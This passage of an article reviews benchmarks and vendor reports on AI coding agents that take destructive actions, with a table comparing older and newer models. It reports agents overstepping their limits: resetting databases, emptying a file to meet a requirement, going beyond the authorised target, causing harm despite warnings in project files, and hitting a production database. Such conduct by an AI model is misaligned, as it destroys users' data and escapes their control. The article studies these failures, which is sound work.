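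They also tested whether stating what the agent may do helps. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, removing that statement raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. For GLM-4.6, the effect was 17.1 percentage points in this set but only 2.6 in the larger, more varied one. A clear statement of limits is worth writing, but it may help less in everyday work than the results from the 76 scenarios suggest.

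*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects. In 186 of these tasks, nobody is attacking the agent and the request is reasonable, but the agent can carry it out in either a safe way or a risky one, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. Excluding runs in which the model failed at the task, Claude Opus 4.6 did something harmful in 60.2% of runs on these tasks and GPT-5.4 in 60.6%.

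In another 241 tasks, a note or setting in the project's own files showed that the requested action would be unsafe, but the average rate of harm across all models was still 82.5%. Claude had a warning of this kind in the production state file, which listed the old database.

Hu and colleagues also repeated 100 tasks with three programs for running the models, and the average rate of harm stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%. This seems inconsistent with the large differences Qu and colleagues found between products. The results may differ because none of the three programs stops to ask the user, while OpenHands does.

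The researchers chose situations in which mistakes were likely, so none of these percentages is the chance that an ordinary session ends in a deletion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected for mistakes most strongly in *VeriHarm-Bench*. They had a model reword ordinary command-line tasks until a weaker agent completed the task but also caused harm. From 1,046 such tasks, they kept the 150 that scored best for quality.

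In one example, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and doesn't add them twice if it runs again. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the first file. The four strong models in the test completed 95% of the tasks on average. In 58% of all runs, they completed the task but also caused the harm, which a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed.

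Grigorev was watching Claude Code and didn't step in, but the agents in these studies mostly worked without a person watching, so the results can't show how often someone would have stepped in.

### Whether newer models do better

AI companies were testing for this problem before Grigorev's accident. In December, OpenAI (2025) issued a system card (a safety report published with a new model) for GPT-5.2-Codex that has a section on avoiding data-destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, also has one.

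OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.6, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were low. Vaughan gives the rates of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulations as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in the table below, and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These rates are thousands of times lower than the benchmark results, mainly because the simulations imitate ordinary use. At the higher rate, a million tasks would still produce about 190 destructive actions, which suggests that the nine public cases in fourteen months are a small fraction of the total.

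GPT-6 Astra seems to have reversed the trend. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. In OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, it set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

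Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Claude Code sessions that contained a destructive action. It replayed each session up to that action, let the model continue, and had another model judge whether the next step was destructive. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes the system card, gives rates of 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. A companion page, *Claude Code*, gives about 15% and 40% for part of the same comparison. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both pages show a large improvement. The rates are high because Anthropic picked sessions that had already gone wrong once.

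Each row below compares an older and a newer model on the same test, and lower is better. The rows measure different things, so the percentages aren't comparable across rows.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed with harm (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.0% | Claude Opus 5: 56.2% |
| Task completed with harm (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 Pro: 53.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50.7% |
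| Harm in a software project (Hu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3: 72.4% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 79.6% |
| Destructive behaviour in simulated use (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5: 0.003% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.019% |
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Destructive next step in a replayed session (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6: 40% to 48% | Claude Mythos Preview: 18% to 25% |

Newer models usually do better, but a new release can be worse than the one before. The three-point difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to mean much. Hu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 caused more harm than its predecessor partly because it was more capable. It failed at fewer tasks, so it had more opportunities to do damage.

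Companies testing their own models reported the largest improvements. Chen and colleagues, who have no such stake in the result, also found Opus 5 clearly safer than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still caused harm in more than half of their runs, and it is the model that hit the Supabase developer's production database in August.
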